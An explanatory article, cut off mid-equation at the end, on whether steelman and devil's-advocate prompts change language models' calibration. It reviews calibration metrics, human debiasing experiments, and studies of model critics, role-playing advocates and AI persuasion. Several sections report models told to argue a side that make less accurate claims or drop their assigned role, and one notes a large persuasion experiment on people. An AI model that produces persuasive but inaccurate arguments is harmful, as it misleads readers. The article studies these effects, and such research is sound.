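# Do steelmanning and devil's-advocate prompts improve or degrade model calibration?

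## What these prompts ask for and how calibration is measured

A steelman is the strongest honest version of a position, stated by someone who need not hold it. The word plays on "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's view that is easy to refute. A devil's advocate argues against a given answer or a prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. The term comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, as the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Users now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to steelman a view or play devil's advocate, often because they want a fairer picture than the model's first answer gives.

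Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives a set of claims 80% confidence, 80% of them are true. Making a model argue the other side could improve calibration if it brings up evidence that the first answer missed. It could also leave the model's confidence unchanged or make calibration worse, and give the user a fluent one-sided case that looks like balanced analysis.

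### One question, four prompts

One example of a question that events will settle is whether the central bank will lower its interest rate at its next meeting. Suppose most economists expect no cut, and the model also answers "no cut" when simply asked. A user could ask the question in four ways.

1. The plain prompt: "Will the bank lower its rate? Give your answer and your confidence in it."
2. The reasons prompt: "List reasons for and against a cut."
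3. The devil's-advocate prompt: "Argue against your answer."
4. The steelman prompt: "Make the strongest case for the minority view."

The plain prompt asks the model for an answer and a number. Researchers use more or less standard wording for it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this version as a baseline: "Read the question, provide your answer, and report your confidence in this answer". The probability the model gives is its stated confidence.

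Under the reasons prompt, the model must give reasons for both sides but isn't assigned one to argue. It can follow the prompt by listing four strong reasons to expect no cut and one weak reason to expect a cut.

The other two prompts assign a side, meaning a position the model must defend regardless of what it would answer if simply asked. "Argue against your answer" bases the side on the model's own earlier reply, so it needs one to work from. "Make the strongest case for the minority view" bases it on what other people believe, so the model must first work out which view is in the minority, and can get this wrong. In the interest-rate example, both prompts produce a case for a cut. They produce different arguments when the model's plain answer already sides with the minority. The devil's-advocate prompt then yields a case for the consensus, while the steelman prompt leads the model to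 elaborate on the answer it was going to give anyway.

As worded above, only the plain prompt asks for a final judgment. The steelman prompt produces an essay in favor of a rate cut, without showing that the same model puts the chance of a cut at 15% under the plain prompt. The essay gives no probability to score, so the model's calibration on it is undefined. To study how such a prompt affects calibration, an experimenter has to add a last step, such as "now give your final answer and the probability that it is right". The wording of this step matters because, after a page of argument for a cut, a bare "how confident are you?" could elicit a rating of the argument, the probability of a cut, or the model's confidence in its own answer.

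### Three measures and what each one misses

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. Write $c_i$ for its stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Nobody can check this for every $p$ with a finite set of questions, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

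$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten equal groups and an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence because it uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence. They therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Across their question sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

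The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

It has a property that ECE lacks. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on what the model states, and the second is smallest when $q = p$. Stating the true probability is therefore always best, and the penalty for stating a different one grows with the square of the difference.

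Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

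Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

These measures can give very different results for the same prompt. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right. Its ECE is the gap between 0.90 and 0.70, which is 0.20. Its Brier score is $(70 \times 0.1^2 + 30 \times 0.9^2)/100 = 0.25$. The table compares this model with four ways a new prompt might change it.

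| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 85% on 60 (51 right), 47.5% on 40 (19 right) | 70 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.71 |
| 99% on those 60, 85% on those 40 | 70 | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A prompt that turns 90% into 70% throughout gets a perfect ECE and a better Brier score. It has also told the reader nothing about which answers are wrong. Someone with time to check 40 of the 100 answers would have to pick them at random and would catch 12 errors on average. With the prompt that yields 85% on some answers and 47.5% on others, the same person checks the doubtful 40 and catches 21. That prompt has added information, and the uniform 70% has not, though ECE rates them equal. (A confidence of 47.5% makes sense only if the questions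 have more than two possible answers. With two, the model should switch to the other one.)

The row with 99% and 85% has the worst ECE in the table, worse than the original model's. But it sorts the answers exactly as well as the best row does, and anyone who knew how often the model was right at each confidence level could correct its numbers.

In the last row, the most worrying case for devil's-advocate prompts, the prompt makes the model abandon ten correct answers and report the same modest confidence in every answer. ECE falls from 0.20 to 0 and the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, even though the model is less accurate. A study therefore has to report accuracy alongside calibration, and preferably the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons after reading an argument for a wrong one.

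The way an experimenter asks for confidence can also outweigh the effect of the prompt under study. Xu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o expert-level chemistry questions and got an ECE of 48.5 percentage points with the plain prompt. When they used a separate step to ask how many of ten questions the model could answer correctly, without requesting the answers, ECE fell to 16.1 points, although accuracy hardly moved (35.0% and 37.8%). An estimate for ten questions may be well calibrated, but it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

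### The model's calibration and the reader's

These measures score only the model's probabilities, but the reader's can also be wrong. Suppose a model, asked plainly, gives a rate cut a 15% chance, and over many such questions the events it rates at 15% happen 15% of the time. A user who asks for a steelman of the case for a cut instead reads four good paragraphs and moves from 20% to 50%. The user is probably worse off, though the model's calibration hasn't changed and no measurement of the model would detect the harm. Conversely, a model that says 95% about everything does little damage to a reader who has learned to ignore the figure.

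The same formulas work for readers. An experimenter asks for the reader's probability before and after the text, waits for the outcome and scores both. Readers are harder to study because the text's effect depends on what else they see. A steelman shown next to the model's plain answer supplements it, but one shown alone may be all the evidence the reader has. Debate, a procedure in which two AI debaters defend opposing answers before a judge, depends on the calibration of the reader, who in this case is the judge.

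### The experiments on people

The idea that arguing against yourself makes your confidence more accurate came from psychology. By the late 1970s, researchers had found that people are too sure of what they know. Only about 75% of the answers they gave 90% confidence were right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people settle on an answer and then focus mainly on the evidence for it. If so, making them write down the evidence against it should help.

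They tested this on 73 volunteers, 68 of whom gave usable data. Each person answered ten two-option general-knowledge questions in the ordinary way (were the Sabines part of ancient India or ancient Rome?) and gave a probability between 50% and 100%. For ten more questions, before choosing an answer, the volunteers filled in a two-by-two table with every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, and the Brier score fell from 0.246 to 0.209. The starting score of 0.246 is poor, because guessing at random and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

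Koriat and colleagues also split the Brier score into three parts, using a method that Allan Murphy had published in 1973. The split shows what kind of improvement they had found:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of right answers, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the share among the $n_k$ answers at confidence level $c_k$. The first term depends only on accuracy. The second is squared calibration error. The third, resolution, measures discrimination because it grows as accuracy varies more across confidence levels. For the model above whose confidence is either 85% or 47.5%, the sum is $0.21 + 0 - 0.034$.

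In the experiment, listing reasons cut the calibration term from 0.022 to 0.005, a change well beyond chance. Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, and the share of right answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. There is therefore firm evidence that people's stated confidence moved closer to their actual accuracy, but only a hint that they got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

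A second experiment, with 200 people, used a simpler task to test which kinds of reasons improve calibration. Participants chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then gave a probability. Writing one reason for the answer had no effect, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing one reason against it improved the calibration term from 0.015 to 0.009, which was significant. Writing one of each improved it from 0.012 to 0.006, which was not significant. This surprised the experimenters, but it may be less surprising than it looks, because the drop was 0.006 in both groups and only the noise around it differed. However, Koriat and colleagues also tested a further 44 people who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and again found no improvement. They noticed that when people wrote both kinds of reason, the one against often just qualified or cast doubt on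 the one in favor. People also found it hard to write reasons against their answer. Of the 66 who had to write only a contradicting reason, 11 wrote mostly or only supporting ones.

In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer (0.00) or against the chosen one (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues concluded that having to write opposing reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be more sure of. This resembles the effect of the prompt that lowers confidence from 90% to 70% on every question.

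If their results carry over to language models, giving reasons for an answer will leave calibration unchanged, and giving reasons against it will lower confidence. A prompt to "list reasons for and against" should then help only if the model makes a serious attempt at the reasons against. If the correlations also carry over, confidence will fall by about as much on right answers as on wrong ones, and an experimenter who reports only ECE will miss this.

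A simpler instruction is to tell people, or models, to be balanced. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this with getting people to consider the opposite possibility. One experiment looked at how people take in new evidence on a social issue, and the other at how they test a first impression of someone's personality. The experimenters told some of the 150 participants to consider the opposite, gave others materials that made it stand out, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. If the same holds for models, "argue that your answer is wrong" should reduce bias more than "be objective", which is easy to test.

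This work measured bias, though, and less bias does not necessarily bring probabilities closer to the truth. Self-reports can also mislead. In an earlier experiment by Lord's group, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two conflicting studies, and each side said its views had become more extreme. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a later paper on the same effect, notes that the experimenters had asked people how their attitudes had changed instead of measuring the change. Later researchers who did measure it found no polarization and, if anything, a slight movement toward the middle. Anyone testing a prompt on a model should likewise compare the model's probabilities before and after the prompt, and put little weight on its statement that it has reconsidered.

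Effects outside these early studies can be modest. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment on anchoring, the pull of a first figure on later judgments. Participants who saw a high anchor put their chance of using a supplier again at 73.5%, compared with 68.2% for those who also considered the opposite. The second group also rated the supplier's costs lower, at 5.75 compared with 6.21, but ratings of its service did not differ reliably. The significant differences were significant only in a one-sided test.

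It is also not entirely clear why considering the opposite works when it does. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024), a review of debiasing methods, lists greater uncertainty among the suggested mechanisms. If that is the main mechanism, the technique helps because most people start out overconfident. It would then worsen calibration for anyone whose confidence was already about right, and a model that is underconfident on easy questions would become more so.

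Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking people for ten counterarguments left them with more hindsight bias than asking for two. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as likely all along once it is known. In the study, 56 students read an account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won, others that the Gurkhas had, and a control group was not told the result. The students who were told a result were asked to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and then to estimate the probability of that alternative. Their estimates averaged 45% when they were asked for two ways and 24% when they were asked for ten. The control group, which rated one side or the other, averaged 55%, which was not reliably different from the 45%.

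A second experiment, with 79 students, asked instead for the chances of the side that had won according to the story. The average estimate was 48% when students did not know the result, 58% when they knew it but listed no thoughts, 54% after they listed two thoughts and 68% after they listed ten. Listing ten thoughts made the bias worse than listing none, and listing two did not reliably reduce it.

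Sanna and colleagues attribute the backfire to how hard the task felt. In the first experiment, students asked for ten thoughts listed 6.7 on average. In the second, students rated the difficulty of the long list at a median of 6 out of 7, against 3 for the short one. They apparently inferred from the difficulty that there were few ways things could have gone differently. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Participants asked to list twelve thoughts about a football game or the 2000 US presidential election again showed more hindsight bias, except when they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend reversed.

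A language model told to write ten counterarguments will usually write ten. If the backfire occurs only when the search for counterarguments visibly runs out, it should not appear here, and a longer list should lower the model's confidence more than a short one. But a model can also write ten fluent objections to a correct answer, so a long list could lower its confidence below its actual accuracy. A backfire could still occur if the later objections are so weak that they make the case against the answer look thin and raise the model's final confidence. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by running the same questions with two and with ten counterarguments and analyzing right and wrong answers separately.

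In the experiments described so far, people mostly produced the opposing thoughts themselves. Someone who reads a model's steelman instead gets an argument that the model wrote on instruction. In Nemeth's experiments at Berkeley, the opposing argument also came from someone else. In the first, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Every participant favored a low sum. The messages that seemed to come from the other three were scripted, as Spirituality & Health describes. In one condition, everyone agreed. In another, one member argued for a high sum out of real conviction. In the last, the same member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

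Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Although both groups had read the same words, those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether the technique would work better if they varied what the group knew about the advocate. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter, and afterwards each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. The group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed the position she was arguing. These variations made no difference. Only sincere dissent produced more and better solutions, even when compared with an advocate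 who believed her position and followed the same script. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is only pretending. The Church also turned to a sincere critic after it dropped the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, when it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce opponent of Mother Teresa, to argue against her sainthood.

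These experiments counted thoughts and solutions. Their tasks had no right answers and participants gave no probabilities, so the results show how people think after role-played dissent, but not whether their confidence becomes better or worse calibrated. They still support a fairly clear prediction that readers who know a model argued a side because a prompt told it to will discount the argument, and may become surer of what they already believed. Labeling a steelman as prompted is honest, but would then make it less persuasive.

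Nemeth's results and those of Koriat and colleagues suggest different effects on the model's own confidence. If a model that has just argued against its answer behaves like a person who wrote down contrary reasons, its confidence should drop. If it behaves like a member of Nemeth's groups, its confidence should hold or even rise, because the instruction still in the conversation marks the argument as an exercise. An experimenter can make this comparison more cleanly on a model than Nemeth could on people, by pasting in the same argument each time and changing only the line that states its source.

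## What a model writes when told to argue a side

A steelman of a rate cut helps only if it contains something worth knowing that the plain answer lacked, such as a weak jobs report. It might also cite a jobs report that doesn't exist or greatly exaggerate what a real one shows, and the prose will be just as fluent.

### Points the first answer left out

Language models' first answers leave out information the models have. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) argues that models tend to reproduce the popular, often-repeated version of a subject and include doubts about it only when asked. Hills, a psychologist, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o questions and followed each answer with "Could you be wrong?"

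The clearest result concerns the "too much choice" effect, in which people with many options often fail to choose or end up less satisfied. ChatGPT's first answer explained the effect, gave evidence for it and advised how to avoid it. It left out a large meta-analysis that pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. When asked the follow-up question, ChatGPT immediately brought up the controversy. A good steelman of the skeptical view should bring out this kind of missing evidence.

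Hills also used a medical question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models report gaps in their knowledge. ChatGPT picked one of the offered answers and justified it by analogy with real medicine. After the follow-up, it wrote that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. Hills then made up a disease, "Clapzym Morphistic Disorder", and ChatGPT identified it as fictional too, so it was probably not just repeating training text about the Glianorex.

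In the remaining case, ChatGPT had to assign the name Sara or John to each word in a list. It gave every family word to Sara and every career word to John, and named the stereotype when asked whether it could be wrong. This is weaker evidence of recovery, because the original prompt had forbidden any additional text, so the model could not have mentioned the stereotype the first time.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, and found much the same with models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. But this is a demonstration, with no accuracy score. All the first answers had a flaw that Hills knew about in advance, and Hills did not try the follow-up question on a set of correct answers. ChatGPT's replies to the naming task and the Glianorex question both began with "Yes, I could be wrong". If it also begins this way after a correct answer and then lists plausible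 doubts, the user can't tell which doubts to take seriously. The follow-up question is also milder than a devil's-advocate prompt, since it assigns no side and lets the model stand by what it wrote.

Medical cases have a known diagnosis, so researchers can score the result. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, play every member of a small hospital team. They used 15 published case reports in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to the wrong diagnosis, and one unpublished case. A "junior resident" gave a first diagnosis. A second resident, the devil's advocate, looked for inconsistencies and argued for alternatives, and a recorder summarized the discussion. Two larger versions of the team added either a specialist or a senior doctor who pointed out biases. The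 first resident then reconsidered and named the most likely diagnosis and one alternative.

In one case, a young woman had sudden chest pain that eased when she sat forward, and her X-ray report mentioned nothing acute. The model first diagnosed a blood clot in the lung. After the discussion, it correctly settled on a collapsed lung, which meant that whoever read the X-ray had missed something.

The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs of each team. After discussion, the smallest team was right in 64% of runs, the team with a specialist in 69% and the team with a senior doctor in 76%. Several features of the study inflate these gains. Ke and colleagues had instructed the first resident to make swift assumptions. They also accepted only one diagnosis before the discussion but either of two after it. In a case of thiamine deficiency, for example, the right answer came first in three of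 five runs and second in the other two. The accuracy of three human doctors, who had no devil's advocate, rose from 27% to 48% when their alternative diagnoses counted as well as their first choice. Every team included the devil's advocate, so the study can't separate the effect of that role from the effect of thinking again.

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested a diagnostic agent on 551 hospital cases covering seven conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia. The agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and gave one diagnosis. In a variant, it could first consult a critic, which the researchers describe as an automated devil's advocate. This separate medical model read the agent's candidate diagnoses and pointed out weaknesses and dangerous alternatives. The critic did not help overall, though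 pneumonia was a partial exception.

| Study | Set-up | Accuracy without or before criticism | Accuracy with or after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Devil's advocate and recorder | 0% | 64% |
| Ke and colleagues | The same, with a specialist | 0% | 69% |
| Ke and colleagues | The same, with a senior doctor | 0% | 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Optional critic | 88.4% | 87.1% |

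Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$, and a critic leads it to repair a share $r$ of its wrong answers and to spoil a share $s$ of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)r,$$

which is an improvement only if $(1-a)r > as$. Ke and colleagues had chosen cases where $a$ turned out to be zero, so their devil's advocate had nothing to spoil. At an accuracy of 88.4%, a critic has to repair wrong answers at more than 7.6 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it repaired one wrong diagnosis in ten and spoiled one right diagnosis in 36, accuracy would fall by the 1.3 points that Zhang and colleagues observed.

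That drop amounts to about seven cases in 551, which could be chance. The agent was also free to ignore the critic, which would dilute any effect. So the study is evidence against a large benefit in ordinary cases, and only weak evidence of harm. Ke's results are hard to use in practice because they apply to wrong answers, and the person writing the prompt doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong.

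### When the facts are against the assigned side

The hospital critic could tailor its objections to each case, but a steelman prompt sets the side in advance. When the facts don't support that side, the model either stops arguing for it or writes less accurate text.

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) measured how often models drop their assigned role. It tested a system that rates political statements by having several models assess each one with the help of a fact-check report. One model takes a critical view, one a balanced view, and one a charitable view, which is close to steelmanning because it looks for the legitimate core of the statement. The models assessed 30 English statements five times each, and another model, Mistral Large, classified each text as defending the statement, attacking it or staying neutral. The charitable advocate below is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the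 critical one is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| How the advocate scored the statement's factual quality | Charitable role kept | Critical role kept |
|---|---|---|
| Selectively distorted | 0% | 78% |
| Opinion or unverifiable | 51% | 0% (two texts only) |
| Largely plausible | 100% | 0% |

Dietrich concludes that a contradicting fact is enough to collapse the charitable role while the critical role largely persists, and compares this to Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a theory that no number of confirmations can prove. The table doesn't support the comparison. The 78% comes from statements that the facts contradict, which are easy for a critic to attack. A fair test of the critic is a statement that the facts support, and the critical role persisted in none of those texts, so both roles collapsed when the facts were against them. In a separate set of runs, Gemini was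 told to criticize the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view with support in mainstream economics. It defended the claim in two of five runs.

Part of this pattern may come from the method. The advocates gave the factual scores, and one that turned against a statement would naturally also score it low. The prompt mattered too. An earlier version told the charitable advocate that fact-check results always take priority over the role, and Claude kept the role in only 10% of texts. A revised version asked it to look for the valid core even of a contradicted statement. This raised the share to 39% on the English statements, but the share stayed at zero for statements that Claude scored as distorted. More objections in the fact-check report may also lower the share. On German statements, Claude's share fell from 48% to 33% when the fact-checker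 found 2.5 contradictions per statement instead of 1.3.

Mistral Large kept the role of charitable advocate more often, in 31% of texts on English statements that it scored as distorted and 17% on German ones. When it failed, it mostly wrote a neutral text, while Claude often attacked the statement. Mistral Large was also the classifier, so it was grading its own texts. The classification records only which side a text took, so a charitable text about a contradicted statement could either describe the concern behind it honestly or misrepresent the facts.

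A model that drops the role on a false statement arguably helps the user, provided the user notices. Someone who asks for the strongest case for a view and gets a critique may conclude that even the best case is weak, though the model never made that case. This is a bigger loss when the disagreement is about values, because a fact check can refute a claim about what a policy does but not a view about what is fair. On ideologically charged English statements, Claude kept the charitable role in 18% of texts, compared with 48% on economic and social policy and 50% on questions where the research is divided.

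Other systems stay in role and keep looking for support. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes one that writes a persuasive essay for an assigned side. It models what a reader on the opposing side believes, plans a few subtopics, searches the web for evidence where a subtopic needs it, and revises the weakest parts of its draft. Revision raised the quality score by 0.32 to 0.47 points out of 5, depending on the dataset. Hu found the sharpest failures when the assigned side went against the empirical consensus, because "no amount of refinement can manufacture grounding the evidence does not support". Once the search has found what evidence exists, more revision can improve only the writing.

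*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest check on what models assert when told to argue a side. In its experiments, 76,977 UK adults took part, and 19 models tried to move people toward an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count and grade 466,769 claims the models made.

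The study compared eight prompts. The most persuasive told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the evidence prompt, and fewer than 10 under the others. But the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

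An instruction similar to "use strong evidence", which many users would add to a steelman prompt as a safeguard, produced more claims in these experiments, but they were less accurate on average. The text may still contain more true claims in total. If 9 of 10 claims are true under one prompt and 15 of 25 under another, the second gives the reader six more true claims and nine more false ones. Whether that is better depends on whether the reader can tell the true claims from the false ones.

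The basic prompt in these experiments asked only for persuasion, but a steelman is supposed to be the strongest honest case. A prompt that insists on honesty may produce more accurate arguments. The models also had several turns of conversation to add claims, whereas a steelman is usually a single piece of text. The loss of accuracy in a typical steelman could therefore be smaller, but the pressure to find more support for a fixed conclusion is the same.

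### Why polish is a poor sign of truth

People often take clear writing and plenty of evidence as signs of a sound argument. These signs are weak when a model was told which side to argue, because it can produce them for either side.

Hu had GPT-5.4 grade essays from five writing methods, each run on three models. Average coherence stayed between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5, while factual accuracy ranged from 2.9 to 4.1. Persuasiveness sometimes fell as accuracy rose. When GPT-5-mini criticized and revised its own essays on posts from an online debate forum, its accuracy score rose from 3.68 to 3.94 and its persuasiveness fell from 3.80 to 3.17. The same happened on Hu's other two datasets. Human readers described some of the self-revised essays as "correct but rigid". The other two models showed no consistent pattern, and all of these scores are one model's judgment. Still, a user who picked the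 most convincing GPT-5-mini draft would often have passed over a more accurate one.

A large number of factual claims can also mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. The number of claims, true or not, therefore predicts fairly well whether an argument will persuade people, but it is a poor guide to whether the argument is right.

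Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated quality from persuasiveness by checking how each model answered when it wasn't assigned a side. They asked four models subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer after rewording, and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the side that matched their prior belief.

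Carro and colleagues then gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported, and all three differences were far larger than chance would explain. Debaters nevertheless tended to do worse with the judge when they argued against their own beliefs.

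The researchers suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and often leads to more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the parallel applies to models.

An obvious position needs little argument, which seems at least as likely an explanation. One question is whether to joke about the height of a stranger who is struggling to reach a shelf. A model defending "no" can just mention the stranger's feelings, but to defend "yes" it has to build a case, and GPT-5-chat may have rewarded the extra material.

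The persuasion result also needs some caution. Claude 3.5 Haiku, judging repeated debates on the same question, chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, they would win more often on the side they believed, even with equally good arguments. The questions also had no right answers, and nobody checked the evidence that GPT-5-chat found convincing. The study does show that a model can write a better-rated argument for a position it rejects when asked.

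Zhang and colleagues used cases with known diagnoses, so they could check whether the style of an agent's reasoning predicted a correct diagnosis. They measured the share of words in the reasoning that referred to clinical concepts such as symptoms and diseases. This share predicted correct diagnoses slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.43. Running the same case five times and checking whether the diagnoses agreed worked far better, with an AUROC of 0.86.

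The amount of hedging did help predict whether the agent was right (AUROC 0.79). Reasoning with fewer words such as "may" and "possible" was more often correct. But this agent was free to express doubt. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they were not allowed to concede, and a steelman prompt also leaves little room for "possibly". When the instruction sets the tone, the amount of hedging reveals little about whether the answer is right. Hedging could mislead even when the agent was free to express doubt. Without the patient's history, the agent's overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, yet its reasoning on pneumonia cases contained fewer hedges than before.

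Bayes' rule gives the general reason. If $H$ is the claim that the bank will cut its rate and $E$ is something the reader observes, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The strength of a piece of evidence is how likely it is if a claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks an interest rate cut is 20% likely. A model told to argue for a cut writes a polished case 98% of the time when a cut is coming and 96% of the time when it isn't. Seeing a polished case should then raise the reader's estimate to only 20.3%. A specific fact that is three times as likely before a cut as before a decision to hold should raise it from 20% to about 43%.

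Even true facts should count for somewhat less if the model selected them to fit its side. In almost any month, someone who looks hard enough can find four true facts that favor a cut, so finding four is weak evidence. The reader should ask whether they are stronger than what the same search would find in a month without a cut.

### Checking a steelman

A more useful measure than polish is the number of points that are new, true and relevant. A point is new if the plain answer did not already make it, true if a source outside the model confirms it, and relevant if the probability of the answer would change should the point turn out to be false. Suppose a steelman of the rate cut makes these five claims:

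| Claim in the steelman | New | True | Relevant | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation has fallen for three months | No, the plain answer said so | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two members of the rate committee called for a cut last week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bank has cut at this meeting every year since 2010 | Yes | No | It would be | No |
| Lower rates would help people with mortgages | Yes | Yes | No, this is a reason to want a cut | No |
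| Economists' forecasts are sometimes wrong | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since this applies to every forecast | No |

The steelman appears to make five arguments but contributes only one. That one may still matter a great deal, so counting is only a first step, and the reader still has to weigh any argument that remains.

A model can do some of this work. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's counts of checkable claims correlated at 0.87 with those of human fact-checkers. Deciding whether a claim is true is harder. Dietrich ran a fact-checking model five times on each statement and kept the findings that came up in at least two runs. This removes one-off errors but not a mistake the model makes every time, so someone still needs to check the claims the argument depends on against the original source. Ratings of relevance also need the narrow definition above, because GPT-5-chat's ratings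 favored arguments against the debater's own belief, and a general impression of relevance may reward elaboration.

A one-line plain answer, as in Hills's naming task, is an unfair baseline because almost everything in the steelman will count as new. A better baseline is an answer with reasons, about as long as the steelman. The reasons prompt, which assigns no side, is a useful second baseline. If it produces the same committee members, assigning a side has added only the risk of stretched claims.

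An experimenter should also run the check on questions where the first answer was right, which Hills and Ke did not do. Correct answers have real evidence against them too, so the count may be above zero. But if a prompt produces as many good points against right answers as against wrong ones, the count can't help a reader decide which answers to doubt.

If the model had a fair chance to search and found nothing new, true and relevant, the position probably has less support than its defenders think. The reader should first check that the text argues for the assigned side, because Claude, in the role of charitable advocate, often argued the opposite.

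## How arguing an assigned side changes the model's own confidence

Suppose a user asks a model to steelman the case for a rate cut, then asks for the probability of a cut. A language model generates each word from the conversation so far, which now includes a page of argument for a cut and none against it. This one-sided text might lead the model to answer 40% when it would have answered 15% if asked directly.

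Some movement is legitimate. Writing the case may bring up the two committee members who called for a cut, and the estimate should then rise. But the user picked the side, and that choice has no bearing on what the bank does. Let $H$ be the claim that the bank will cut, and let $A$ be the text the model writes when told to argue for a cut. For anyone who reasons consistently,

$$\mathbb{E}[P(H \mid A)] = P(H),$$

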